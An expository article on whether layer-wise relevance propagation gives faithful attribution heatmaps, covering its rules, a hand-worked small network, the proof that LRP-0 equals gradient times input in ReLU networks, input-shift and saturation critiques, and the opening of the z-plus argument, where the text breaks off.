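# Theoretical critiques of layer-wise relevance propagation as a faithful attribution method

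## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and what a faithful heatmap would be

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output of a trained neural network. It starts from the score the network gives a class, such as "rooster", and passes that score backwards through the layers until every input, such as a pixel, has a share of it. That share is the input's relevance, and a heatmap is an image of all the pixels' relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Much of its later development came from the same circle of researchers at TU Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and partner institutes, called the Berlin group here.

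People use relevance heatmaps to check what a network relies on. The Alan Turing Institute's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page gives the example of a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, where a radiologist checks which anatomical regions carry the relevance to verify the diagnosis. This only works if the heatmap reflects what the network computed, and critics have argued on mathematical grounds that it often does not. They proved that one family of LRP rules reduces to a simple gradient formula in a common type of network, and showed that another family gives almost the same heatmap for every class.

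### The question behind a heatmap

An LRP heatmap is meant to show how much each input contributed to the network's score for a given image. Other questions about the network are also reasonable, and in the talk *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, Binder (2022), one of LRP's inventors, says there are as many definitions of explanation as there are questions. His list includes how sensitive the output is to the inputs, which linear function approximates the network locally, and which other examples are close by in the network's feature space.

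Sensitivity is the easiest of these to confuse with contribution. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity is high on parts of the empty street because something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score, but the empty street is hardly why the photograph scored as a scooter. In a linear classifier that sums terms $w_p x_p$, input $p$ contributes $w_p x_p$, while its sensitivity is $|w_p|$ or $w_p^2$, which is the same whether or not the feature is present in the image.

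### The backward pass

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron $k$ in such a network takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds the products and a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}, \qquad a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

The product $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and its output for a class is that class's logit. The softmax function usually turns the logits into probabilities, but LRP leaves it out and starts from the logit.

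To explain a class, one sets the relevance of its output neuron to the logit and the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. Then one works down, layer by layer. Every neuron $k$ splits its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, and each lower neuron adds up what it gets from above. In the simplest version the split is proportional to the contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

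The other rules keep this form and change what stands in for $z_{jk}$, or split positive and negative contributions separately.

For a given $k$ the fractions add up to 1, so the layer below receives exactly as much relevance as the layer above had. This property is called conservation, and applying it at every layer makes the pixel relevances sum to the logit. In practice conservation is approximate, because some relevance goes to the biases. One can treat the bias as one more input with activation 1, and Bach and colleagues calculate that a neuron with bias $b_k$ and total input $z_k$ (bias included) passes on only the fraction $1 - b_k/z_k$ of its relevance. They suggest that one can spread the missing part over the neurons below.

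Conservation has remained central to LRP. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), which extends LRP to ResNet, a widely used image architecture, presents conservation as a key aspect of the method. Conservation was also nearly all that the original definition required. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints on how relevance flows and did not specify an algorithm, so many rules that produce different heatmaps count as LRP.

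### The rules and their treatment of negative contributions

The rules differ mainly in how they treat inputs that contribute negatively to a neuron. $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ passes to neuron $j$, and a superscript plus or minus denotes the positive or negative part of a number.

LRP-0 is the proportional split above:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

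The rule treats positive and negative contributions alike. If a neuron has a positive total, an input with a negative contribution gets relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance, $R_k$. Problems arise when large contributions nearly cancel, because the inputs can then get arbitrarily large multiples of $R_k$. For example, contributions of 100 and −99 total 1, so the two inputs get $100R_k$ and $-99R_k$.

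Epsilon-LRP adds a small stabilising term $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the sign of the total:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_i z_{ik}\big)}\, R_k .$$

Negative contributions still count in full, but the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ shrinks every share, most of all at neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. It absorbs part of the relevance, so relevance is not fully conserved. In the example with 100 and −99, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 halves both shares, and half of the neuron's relevance disappears.

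The alpha-beta rule splits the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

(The 2015 paper puts a plus sign before $\beta$, so its condition is $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Later papers use the form given here.) The positive contributions together get $\alpha R_k$ and the negative ones together get $-\beta R_k$, whatever their sizes. A neuron with positive contributions totalling 100 and negative ones totalling $-1$ divides its relevance between the two groups just as a neuron with totals of 100 and $-99$ does. This removes the blow-up but also discards how close the positive and negative contributions came to cancelling. Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

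Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}\, R_k .$$

Negative contributions drop out altogether. From a positive logit, no input can ever get negative relevance.

The gamma rule, which the Berlin group added later, lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. It boosts the positive weights by an adjustable amount $\gamma$ before the proportional split:

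$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k .$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the rule is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative contributions stay in the sum but matter less, and in the limit the rule becomes z-plus.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, two hidden neurons and two classes, with no biases:

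$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2) = 1,$$
$$A = 3h_1 - h_2 = 2, \qquad B = -h_1 + 2h_2 = 1 .$$

LRP-0 explains class A by starting with relevance 2 at its output. The contributions there are 3 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$, with total 2, so $h_1$ gets relevance 3 and $h_2$ gets −1. The contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, with total 1, so it passes $2 \times 3 = 6$ to $x_1$ and $-1 \times 3 = -3$ to $x_2$. The contributions to $h_2$ are −1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, also with total 1, so it passes $-1 \times -1 = 1$ to $x_1$ and $2 \times -1 = -2$ to $x_2$. The heatmap for A is therefore (7, −5), which sums to the logit of 2. Multiplying each input by the derivative of the logit with respect to it gives the same heatmap, and this match is not specific to the example.

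The z-plus rule gives a different heatmap, (2, 0). Only $h_1$ contributes positively to A, so it receives all the relevance, which then goes entirely to $x_1$ because only $x_1$ contributes positively to $h_1$.

| Rule | Heatmap for A (logit 2) | Heatmap for B (logit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (7, −5) | (−4, 5) |
| Epsilon-LRP, $\varepsilon = 1$ | (2.33, −1.67) | (−1, 1.25) |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | (10, −8) | (−4, 5) |
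| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (3.33, −1.33) | (−0.89, 1.89) |
| Z-plus | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

Every row except epsilon-LRP conserves relevance exactly. In that row, only a third of A's logit reaches the inputs because an $\varepsilon$ of 1 is extremely large here. All five rules give $x_1$ the most relevance for A and $x_2$ the most for B, but they differ on whether $x_2$ counts against A a lot, a little or not at all. The z-plus heatmaps for the two classes have nothing in common in this network, but that depends on each class being supported by one hidden neuron of its own.

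### Faithfulness and its neighbours

The usual goal is a faithful heatmap, one that reflects what the network computed, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues require each relevance value to indicate how much its input contributed to the output. They say the heatmap has to pick out "the features actually used by the model, otherwise it is useless". It is easy to replace this requirement with one that is simpler to check.

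One such substitute is plausibility, meaning that the heatmap makes sense to the person looking at it. The same chapter describes a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. A faithful heatmap for that classifier highlights the tag, even though this looks wrong to the viewer. Highlighting the horse would be more plausible but would hide the fault the user needed to find.

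Localisation of the object is another. It is tempting to score a heatmap by how much of its relevance falls inside an outline of the object, and Bach and colleagues explain why they declined to do so. They trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, to 99.2% accuracy, and computed heatmaps with LRP-0. Much of the evidence for a "4" lay on blank paper at the top of the image, where a "9" would have a stroke to close its loop. They then inverted background pixels, starting with the ones with the highest relevance. The score for the true digit fell fast, and threes turned into eights. When they inverted pixels with relevance near zero instead, the score fell only slowly. So the network really did use the blank paper, and an outline of the pen strokes would have marked the heatmap down for showing it. (They admit that digits suit their method, since a network learns them well and probably learns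 something close to what people look for.)

Samek, Arras and colleagues list conservation among the measurable aspects of faithfulness, along with a meaningful sign and a dependence on how the model uses the feature in the particular image. But the 2015 paper already contains a map that conserves relevance and still misleads. It divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the *absolute* size of their contributions. In the small network, $h_1$ adds 3 to the logit of A and $h_2$ takes away 1, so the absolute split gives them relevance 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to the logit, 2, as conservation requires, but the map presents $h_2$ as evidence for A when it is evidence against A. An even cruder map gives every input an equal share of the logit, (1, 1) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B, which conserves relevance but contains no information about which input mattered.

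Even for the small network, it is harder to say what a faithful heatmap would be. For a linear model with no bias, $w_i x_i$ has all the properties one would want. For a product such as $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, an example from Samek, Arras and colleagues, the two inputs matter only jointly, and no split of the output between them is obviously correct. ReLUs cause a milder form of the same problem. One could measure an input's contribution in the small network by setting that input to zero. Without $x_1$ the logit of A drops from 2 to −2, and without $x_2$ it rises from 2 to 6. That suggests contributions of 4 and −4, which sum to 0 and not to 2. By this measure, LRP-0's scores of (7, −5) have the right signs but are too large in magnitude, while z-plus's scores of (2, 0) miss that $x_2$ lowers the logit of A. Zero is also only one of many values that could represent an absent input. Samek,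 Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, and they do not offer one.

### What a faithful heatmap must depend on

The lack of a full definition does not put faithfulness beyond testing, because some conditions have to hold under any sensible definition.

The first is dependence on the class. In the small network, $x_1$ supports A and counts against B. A method that gives both classes the same heatmap must be wrong about at least one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which heatmap is right. This holds only if the two logits depend on the inputs in different ways. If B's logit were half of A's, the heatmaps should have the same shape.

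The same reasoning applies to the layers. Suppose we keep the hidden neurons as they are and replace class A with $A' = -h_1 + 3h_2$. The hidden activations are unchanged and the logit is still 2, but $x_2$ now supports the class, since setting it to zero lowers $A'$ from 2 to −2. The LRP-0 heatmap changes from (7, −5) to (−5, 7). A method that used only the input, the first-layer weights and the value of the logit would produce the same heatmap for both networks, so it would be wrong about A or $A'$. More generally, if changing a layer's weights changes which inputs drive the logit, a faithful heatmap has to change too.

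A heatmap can be rejected if it doesn't respond to the class or to a layer's weights, but responding to both doesn't show that it is faithful. Suppose a method computes the LRP-0 heatmap and then swaps the two inputs' scores, giving (−5, 7) for A and (5, −4) for B. Its heatmaps respond to the class and to the weights of both layers, contain both signs, and conserve relevance exactly. Yet the heatmap for A shows $x_2$ as supporting A, even though removing $x_2$ triples that logit.

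### The case for LRP

The method's developers, Bach and colleagues, first argue that the gradient, the obvious alternative, does not capture what they want to explain. A gradient lists the derivative for each input and describes how the output would change if the image changed slightly. They want to know what distinguishes this image from a state of maximal uncertainty, where the classifier's output is zero. The gradient at the image need not point towards any such state nearby, so they conclude that derivatives at that point "are not useful for achieving our aim".

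Samek, Arras and colleagues explain why LRP works one layer at a time instead of approximating the whole network by a linear function around a nearby reference image with output zero. The whole-network approximation fails in deep networks because good reference images are hard to find, a single linear function cannot capture local and global effects at once, and the gradients are "shattered", or so erratic that heatmaps built on them are noisy. Working layer by layer replaces this intractable approximation with many simple ones. The group derives most of LRP's rules from such layer-wise steps in a theory called deep Taylor decomposition.

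They defend the preference for positive contributions on similar grounds. In a deep stack of convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across the image), it can be hard to identify each pixel's individual positive or negative effect. They find it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and rules that favour positive contributions do this. On this view, the detail lost by using the z-plus and gamma rules was mostly noise.

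An LRP heatmap takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds per second. LRP needs no sampling, and because its rules never use a derivative, Bach and colleagues could apply them to models that are not continuous. Samek, Montavon and colleagues report that on ImageNet photographs, disturbing the regions that LRP ranks highest lowers the classification score faster than disturbing those that sensitivity ranks highest. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page also reports tests on controlled tasks where the right answer is known in advance.

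The developers do not claim that any one rule suits every model, and they advise using different rules for different layers of the same network. The Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations that choosing a rule takes expertise and significantly affects the result, as it did in the small network. Samek, Arras and colleagues, who are among the developers, write that LRP-0 heatmaps closely follow the network's gradient and become noisy in deep networks, and they would reserve the rule for simple functions such as the very top layers. This is a substantial concession, because the method's founding paper distinguished it from derivatives.

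## Why epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in ReLU networks

For the small network, LRP-0 gave the same heatmap as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the logit with respect to that input. The two methods agree in every ReLU network if LRP-0 is applied in all layers and its denominators include the biases. Epsilon-LRP approaches the same heatmap as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

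Two papers proved the equality in 2016. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues) included a proof while presenting DeepLIFT, a rival attribution method. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues) gave another in an appendix. Its four authors all worked at TU Berlin, and one of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, had co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They counted the equality in epsilon-LRP's favour.

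### The proof

We write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a coefficient, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and follow the coefficients down through the network from the output. The explained class starts with relevance equal to its logit, so its coefficient is 1, and every other class has coefficient 0.

Now suppose that relevance has this form for every neuron $k$ in some layer. LRP-0 then gives neuron $j$ in the layer below

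$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}\; a_k c_k .$$

The denominator is the total input to neuron $k$, bias included. If the neuron is active, the ReLU leaves that total unchanged, so the denominator equals $a_k$ and the two cancel. (The output neuron has no ReLU, so they cancel there as well.) If the neuron is silent, it has no relevance to pass on. This leaves

$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, c_k .$$

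So relevance has the same form one layer down, and repeating the step takes us to the inputs.

The recursion for the coefficients is the chain rule. Writing $f$ for the logit, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k},$$

where $\partial a_k / \partial a_j$ is $w_{jk}$ if neuron $k$ is active and 0 if it is silent. The coefficients and the derivatives start from the same values at the output and follow the same recursion, so they are equal everywhere. At the inputs,

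$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

In the small network both hidden neurons are active, so we can drop the ReLUs and expand:

$$A = 3(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) - (-x_1 + x_2) = 7x_1 - 2.5x_2 .$$

The derivatives are 7 and −2.5, and multiplying them by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives (7, −5). For class B the expansion is $-4x_1 + 2.5x_2$, which gives (−4, 5). Both match the LRP-0 heatmaps.

The cancellation also limits the relevances for the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99, because $R_k$ is proportional to the total. If the contributions are 100 and −99.999, the first input gets $100{,}000\,R_k$, but $R_k$ is only $0.001\,c_k$, so the input still gets $100\,c_k$. Near-cancellation makes the relevances large compared with the neuron's output, but not arbitrarily large.

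### Biases and the stabiliser

The last point depends on including the bias in the denominator. Take a neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a bias of 1, and so an activation of 1.01. With the bias included, the inputs get $5c_k$ and $-4.99c_k$. Without it, the denominator is 0.01, which no longer cancels the activation, and the inputs get $505c_k$ and about $-504c_k$. This version conserves relevance exactly because nothing goes to the bias, but it no longer equals gradient times input and can blow up.

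Whether the denominator includes the bias matters for diagnosing bad heatmaps. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports poor LRP-0 heatmaps for a three-layer digit classifier and for VGG-16, a much deeper image network, and attributes them to small denominators. This explanation is plausible for the paper's formula, in which the denominator is the weighted sum without a bias. If the denominator includes the bias, small denominators cancel and any noise must come from the gradient.

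The equality is also exact only at $\varepsilon = 0$. With a positive $\varepsilon$, an active neuron no longer cancels completely, and the recursion becomes

$$c_j = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\; c_k .$$

At the output, the same factor applies with the absolute value of the logit. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as replacing the ReLU's slope, a step from 0 to 1, with an "attenuated step". The factor is near 1 for strongly active neurons and near 0 for barely active ones. In the small network with $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is 2/3 at the output for class A and 1/2 at both hidden neurons, so the heatmap shrinks to a third, from (7, −5) to (2.33, −1.67). Its values keep the same proportions only because the two hidden neurons are equally active.

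Opinions differ on whether this damping is useful. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats $\varepsilon$ as a nuisance because its value is somewhat arbitrary and can distort the result, whereas computing gradient times input directly needs no stabiliser because it involves no division. *Faster ISNet*, which uses LRP heatmaps during training to stop classifiers relying on image backgrounds, reports that epsilon-LRP works better for this than LRP-0 and attributes the advantage to less noise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network and gets importance scores that resemble gradient times input but are smoother. Epsilon-LRP is therefore gradient times input for practical purposes when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, but suppresses weakly active neurons when $\varepsilon$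 is large.

### Other activation functions

The step that needed the ReLU was replacing the ratio of a neuron's output to its total input with the slope of its activation function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the ratio and so obtain a result for any activation function $f(z)$. Epsilon-LRP, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to neglect, is the input times a modified gradient. One computes this modified gradient with the ordinary chain rule, except that at every nonlinearity

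$$f'(z) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{f(z)}{z} .$$

Whether LRP differs from the gradient then depends only on how these two quantities compare. The table gives both for a neuron with a clearly positive total input and for one with a total input of almost zero.

| Activation | Slope at $z=2$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z=2$ | Slope at $z=0.01$ | $f(z)/z$ at $z=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
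| Tanh | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 50.2 |
| Softplus | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 69.8 |

For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. This is arguably an improvement on the gradient, because a tanh neuron near its maximum still passes on relevance even though its slope is almost zero. The sigmoid and softplus functions are not zero at $z = 0$, so their ratio becomes very large near zero, limited only by the stabiliser. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP did not produce meaningful heatmaps for networks with these two activations. They suggest that the large ratio concentrates the relevance on a few pixels.

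Shrikumar and colleagues state their equivalence for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. The ratio of an activation's output to its input equals the slope only where the linear piece lies on a line through the origin. Both pieces of ReLU meet this condition, as do those of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. But if a function rises linearly to 1 and then stays flat, the flat piece fails the condition, since at $z = 2$ the slope is 0 and the ratio is 0.5.

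The proof covers max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in a group, as long as LRP assigns all the relevance to that activation. The layer's derivative is 1 for that activation and 0 for the rest of the group. The proof does not cover layers that multiply activations together, such as the gates of recurrent networks or the attention layers of transformers.

The general form also shows when epsilon-LRP matches DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with the activation it has on a reference input chosen by the user, such as an all-zero image. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the factor at each nonlinearity is

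$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's total on the reference input. If the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and $f(0) = 0$, then every $\bar z$ and $f(\bar z)$ is zero and the factor reduces to $f(z)/z$.

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0, DeepLIFT with a zero reference and gradient times input all give the same attributions. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives them too. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. When the reference is zero, moving along the line only scales every activation up, so no neuron switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. All four methods give (7, −5) for class A in the small network.

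### Does the equality make LRP-0 unfaithful?

The equality undercuts the developers' arguments against using derivatives and against approximating the whole network by one linear function. In a ReLU network, LRP-0's layer-by-layer procedure gives exactly the same heatmap as one linear function, the network's tangent at the image.

Concluding that LRP-0 is unfaithful requires the further premise that gradient times input is unfaithful, which isn't obvious. In an appendix on the implications of their proof, Kindermans and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion. A ReLU network computes a linear function of its input when the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed, and gradient times input splits that function into its terms. They therefore call the result a "valid decomposition" of what the network computes for that data point, but add that this assumes data without noise or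 distracting patterns.

Gradient times input also measures contribution, whereas the gradient alone measures sensitivity. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, two investments produce a future capital of $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar would earn more there. But with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, gradient times input correctly attributes \$105,000 to the first and \$10,000 to the second. Criticism of gradient times input therefore has to be based on its behaviour in nonlinear networks.

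### Shattered gradients

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with one linear function for each combination of active and inactive neurons. In a deep network, a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off and so change the gradient sharply, a problem known as shattered gradients.

A single neuron is enough to show the effect. Take

$$f(x) = x + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.999) .$$

At $x = 1$ the output is 1.1 and the slope is 101, so LRP-0 gives $x$ a relevance of 101, and the neuron's bias takes −99.9. At $x = 0.998$ the neuron is silent, the output is 0.998, and so is the relevance. The output has changed by about 0.1 and the relevance by 100. The value of 101 is correct for the linear function that applies at $x = 1$, which is $101x - 99.9$. As a measure of what $x$ contributed it is badly wrong, because setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by only 1.1. (An $\varepsilon$ of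 0.01 at this neuron would bring the relevance down to about 10, which is how the stabiliser suppresses noise.)

In real networks the problem grows with depth. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Berlin group, states that LRP-0 and epsilon-LRP work well for shallow models such as LeNet-5, an early digit classifier, but give overly complex heatmaps for deeper ones. *ECQx* (2021), which uses LRP to decide which network weights to compress, gives the same reason for preferring the alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers.

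A messy heatmap could still be faithful to a messy function, so a better test is whether its values predict how the output changes when inputs are removed. Ancona and colleagues set random sets of inputs to zero and compared the change in the output with the summed attributions of those inputs. They used sets of different sizes and a thousand samples per dataset. For a shallow classifier of film reviews that behaved almost linearly, the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size. For Inception V3, a deep image network, all the gradient-based methods they tested, including epsilon-LRP, were poor at predicting the sign of an input's effect. This is better evidence against LRP-0 than the look of the heatmaps, although an image with pixels set to zero may be unlike anything the network was trained on, which is a common weakness of removal tests.

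No method could pass this test completely. Ancona and colleagues prove that if a network is not linear, none of the methods they compare can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs. In the small network, removing the inputs one at a time gave contributions of 4 and −4 to the logit of A, but removing both lowers it by 2. No pair of scores fits all three results. LRP-0's scores of (7, −5) match the joint removal but neither single removal, while scores of (4, −4) match both single removals but not the joint one. The shattering objection is serious because this unavoidable error becomes large for LRP-0 in deep networks.

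### Saturation and silent neurons

An inactive ReLU neuron has zero gradient, but its inactivity can still affect the network's output. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which two inputs feed one hidden neuron. When both inputs are 0, the neuron's activation is 2 and the network's output is 0.5. When both are −1, the neuron is inactive and the output is 0.1. Changing the inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4, but the gradient at (−1, −1) is zero, so gradient times input gives both inputs a score of zero. DeepLIFT compares the two states and divides the drop between the inputs, assigning about −0.13 to one and −0.27 to the other.

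They also tested this on a network trained to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occur together in a DNA sequence. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns and gradient times input misses GATA. The network's activations were PReLUs, which are leaky ReLUs with a learned slope, so LRP-0 would have missed it too. This single example, chosen by DeepLIFT's developers, shows that the failure can happen in a trained network, but not how often it does.

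Biases are part of the cause. In a ReLU network without biases, the LRP-0 relevances sum to the logit, so they cannot all be zero unless the logit is zero. In the two-input example, the remaining output of 0.1 comes entirely from a bias. Trained networks usually have biases, though, and changing the LRP rule doesn't help. All the rules described so far give a neuron relevance in proportion to its activation or to some reweighting of it, so a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance and passes none down. The weakness therefore also affects LRP rules that the proof doesn't cover.

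### The input-shift argument

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, so it depends on where zero falls on the input scale. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues raised this as an objection in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). Kindermans had also led the 2016 proof.

A neuron with weight 2, input 1 and no bias outputs 2, and LRP-0 gives the input a relevance of 2. If we add 3 to the input, as a change in how an image file encodes brightness might do, and set the bias to −6, the output is still $2 \times 4 - 6 = 2$. The derivative is also still 2, but the relevance of the input is now $4 \times 2 = 8$, and that of the bias is −6. In general, adding a vector $m$ to every input and subtracting $w^{\mathsf T} m$ from each first-layer bias leaves all activations above the input unchanged, but it changes the relevances that LRP-0 assigns.

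Leaving the bias out of the denominator doesn't solve the problem in general. It works in this example because the single input gets the whole output of 2 in both cases. But if we add a second input with value 1 and weight 1, the output becomes 3, and the two inputs receive relevances of (2, 1) before the same shift of the first input and (2.67, 0.33) after it.

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. One network received images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other received the same images with values between −1 and 0, with biases adjusted to compensate. Both reached 98.3% accuracy. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input and LRP gave different heatmaps for the two networks. The researchers then shifted the inputs by a picture of a chequered box instead of a constant, and the box appeared in the heatmaps although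 it had no effect on any prediction.

How pixels are encoded may also explain two conflicting observations about LRP-0 on digits. A pixel with value 0 gets zero relevance, whatever the network does with it. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) scaled their images between 0 and 1 and found almost no relevance outside the digit, which they explained partly by the zero inputs. Bach and colleagues, using the same rule, found evidence for a "4" on the blank paper above it, which is possible only if blank pixels had a value other than 0. Readers therefore need to know the encoding before they use an LRP-0 heatmap to judge whether a network uses the background.

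How damaging this is depends on what one expects of a heatmap. A contribution is always relative to some alternative, which for LRP-0 is zero. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so one heatmap roughly shows contributions compared with a black pixel and the other compared with a white pixel. On this view, neither heatmap misrepresents the computation, but nobody chose the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that epsilon-LRP shares this implicit zero reference, and it applies the method to the variables of a simplified model of convection, where a value of zero need not mean that anything is absent. Methods with an explicit reference can also be affected by a shift. In the 2017 experiments, the constant shift did not change the attributions from integrated gradients with a black reference image, but the chequered shift did. An LRP-0 heatmap is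 therefore incomplete without a statement of what zero means, and a user who ignores this can get I-shaped or box-shaped artefacts.

Applying LRP's flat rule in the first layer makes the heatmap immune to compensated input shifts. The rule, described by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs regardless of their values, and a compensated shift changes nothing above the input. However, the heatmap loses resolution because the rule cannot distinguish between pixels that feed the same neuron. The z-plus rule remains sensitive to the shift when used in the first layer because it multiplies weights by input values.

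### The reply that LRP is a family of rules

The Berlin group does not dispute the proof. Kohlbrenner and colleagues state that LRP-0 applied throughout a ReLU network is identical to gradient times input and that epsilon-LRP is "highly similar". They respond that LRP is a family of rules to be mixed across layers, and that using one rule everywhere was an early practice that often gave suboptimal explanations.

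The proof covers only epsilon-LRP. Changing the rule breaks the cancellation, so the equivalence does not hold for LRP in general. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP rules as "modified gradients" because they all multiply one term per connection and add up the paths, as the chain rule does. But for the z-plus or gamma rule, those terms are not the network's derivatives, so the heatmap is not gradient times input and objections to gradient times input do not automatically apply. The proof does not show whether such heatmaps are better.

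Even if the reply is right, anyone who used LRP-0, or epsilon-LRP with a small $\varepsilon$, on a whole ReLU network was in effect computing gradient times input, and any claim that it improved on gradients was mistaken. The equality also holds for part of the recommended composite rules, which commonly use LRP-0 or epsilon-LRP with a small $\varepsilon$ for the fully connected layers near the output. By the same proof, the relevance leaving those layers is exactly or nearly activation times gradient. In the small network, the hidden relevances of 3 and −1 are the two activations multiplied by the derivatives of A.

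LRP-0 satisfies LRP's original definition, apart from the relevance that goes to the biases. Anyone who concedes that its heatmaps are still too noisy to use in deep networks must also concede the larger point that LRP's principles don't guarantee a good explanation. The quality then has to come from the choice of rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that the established practice for choosing rules had emerged "based however on humanly observed evidence alone", which is why they set out to measure its effects.

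The obvious replacement for LRP-0 is a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, such as the alpha-beta rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that the alpha-beta rule, applied throughout a network, resists shattering and gives visually pleasing heatmaps, but tends to highlight similar features whichever class is being explained.

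## Why the z-plus rule gives nearly the same heatmap for every class

The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule without the negative contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, its heatmaps for different classes become identical, apart from their overall scale, as a network gets deeper. They also observed this effect in experiments on networks of ordinary depth.

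### The backward pass as a product of matrices

For a given image, the z-plus rule fixes the fraction of relevance that each neuron passes to each neuron in the layer below, whichever class one explains. We can collect these fractions for layer $l$ in a matrix $Z_l$, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. If $r_l$ lists the relevances in layer $l$, then

$$r_{l-1} = Z_l\, r_l, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n .$$

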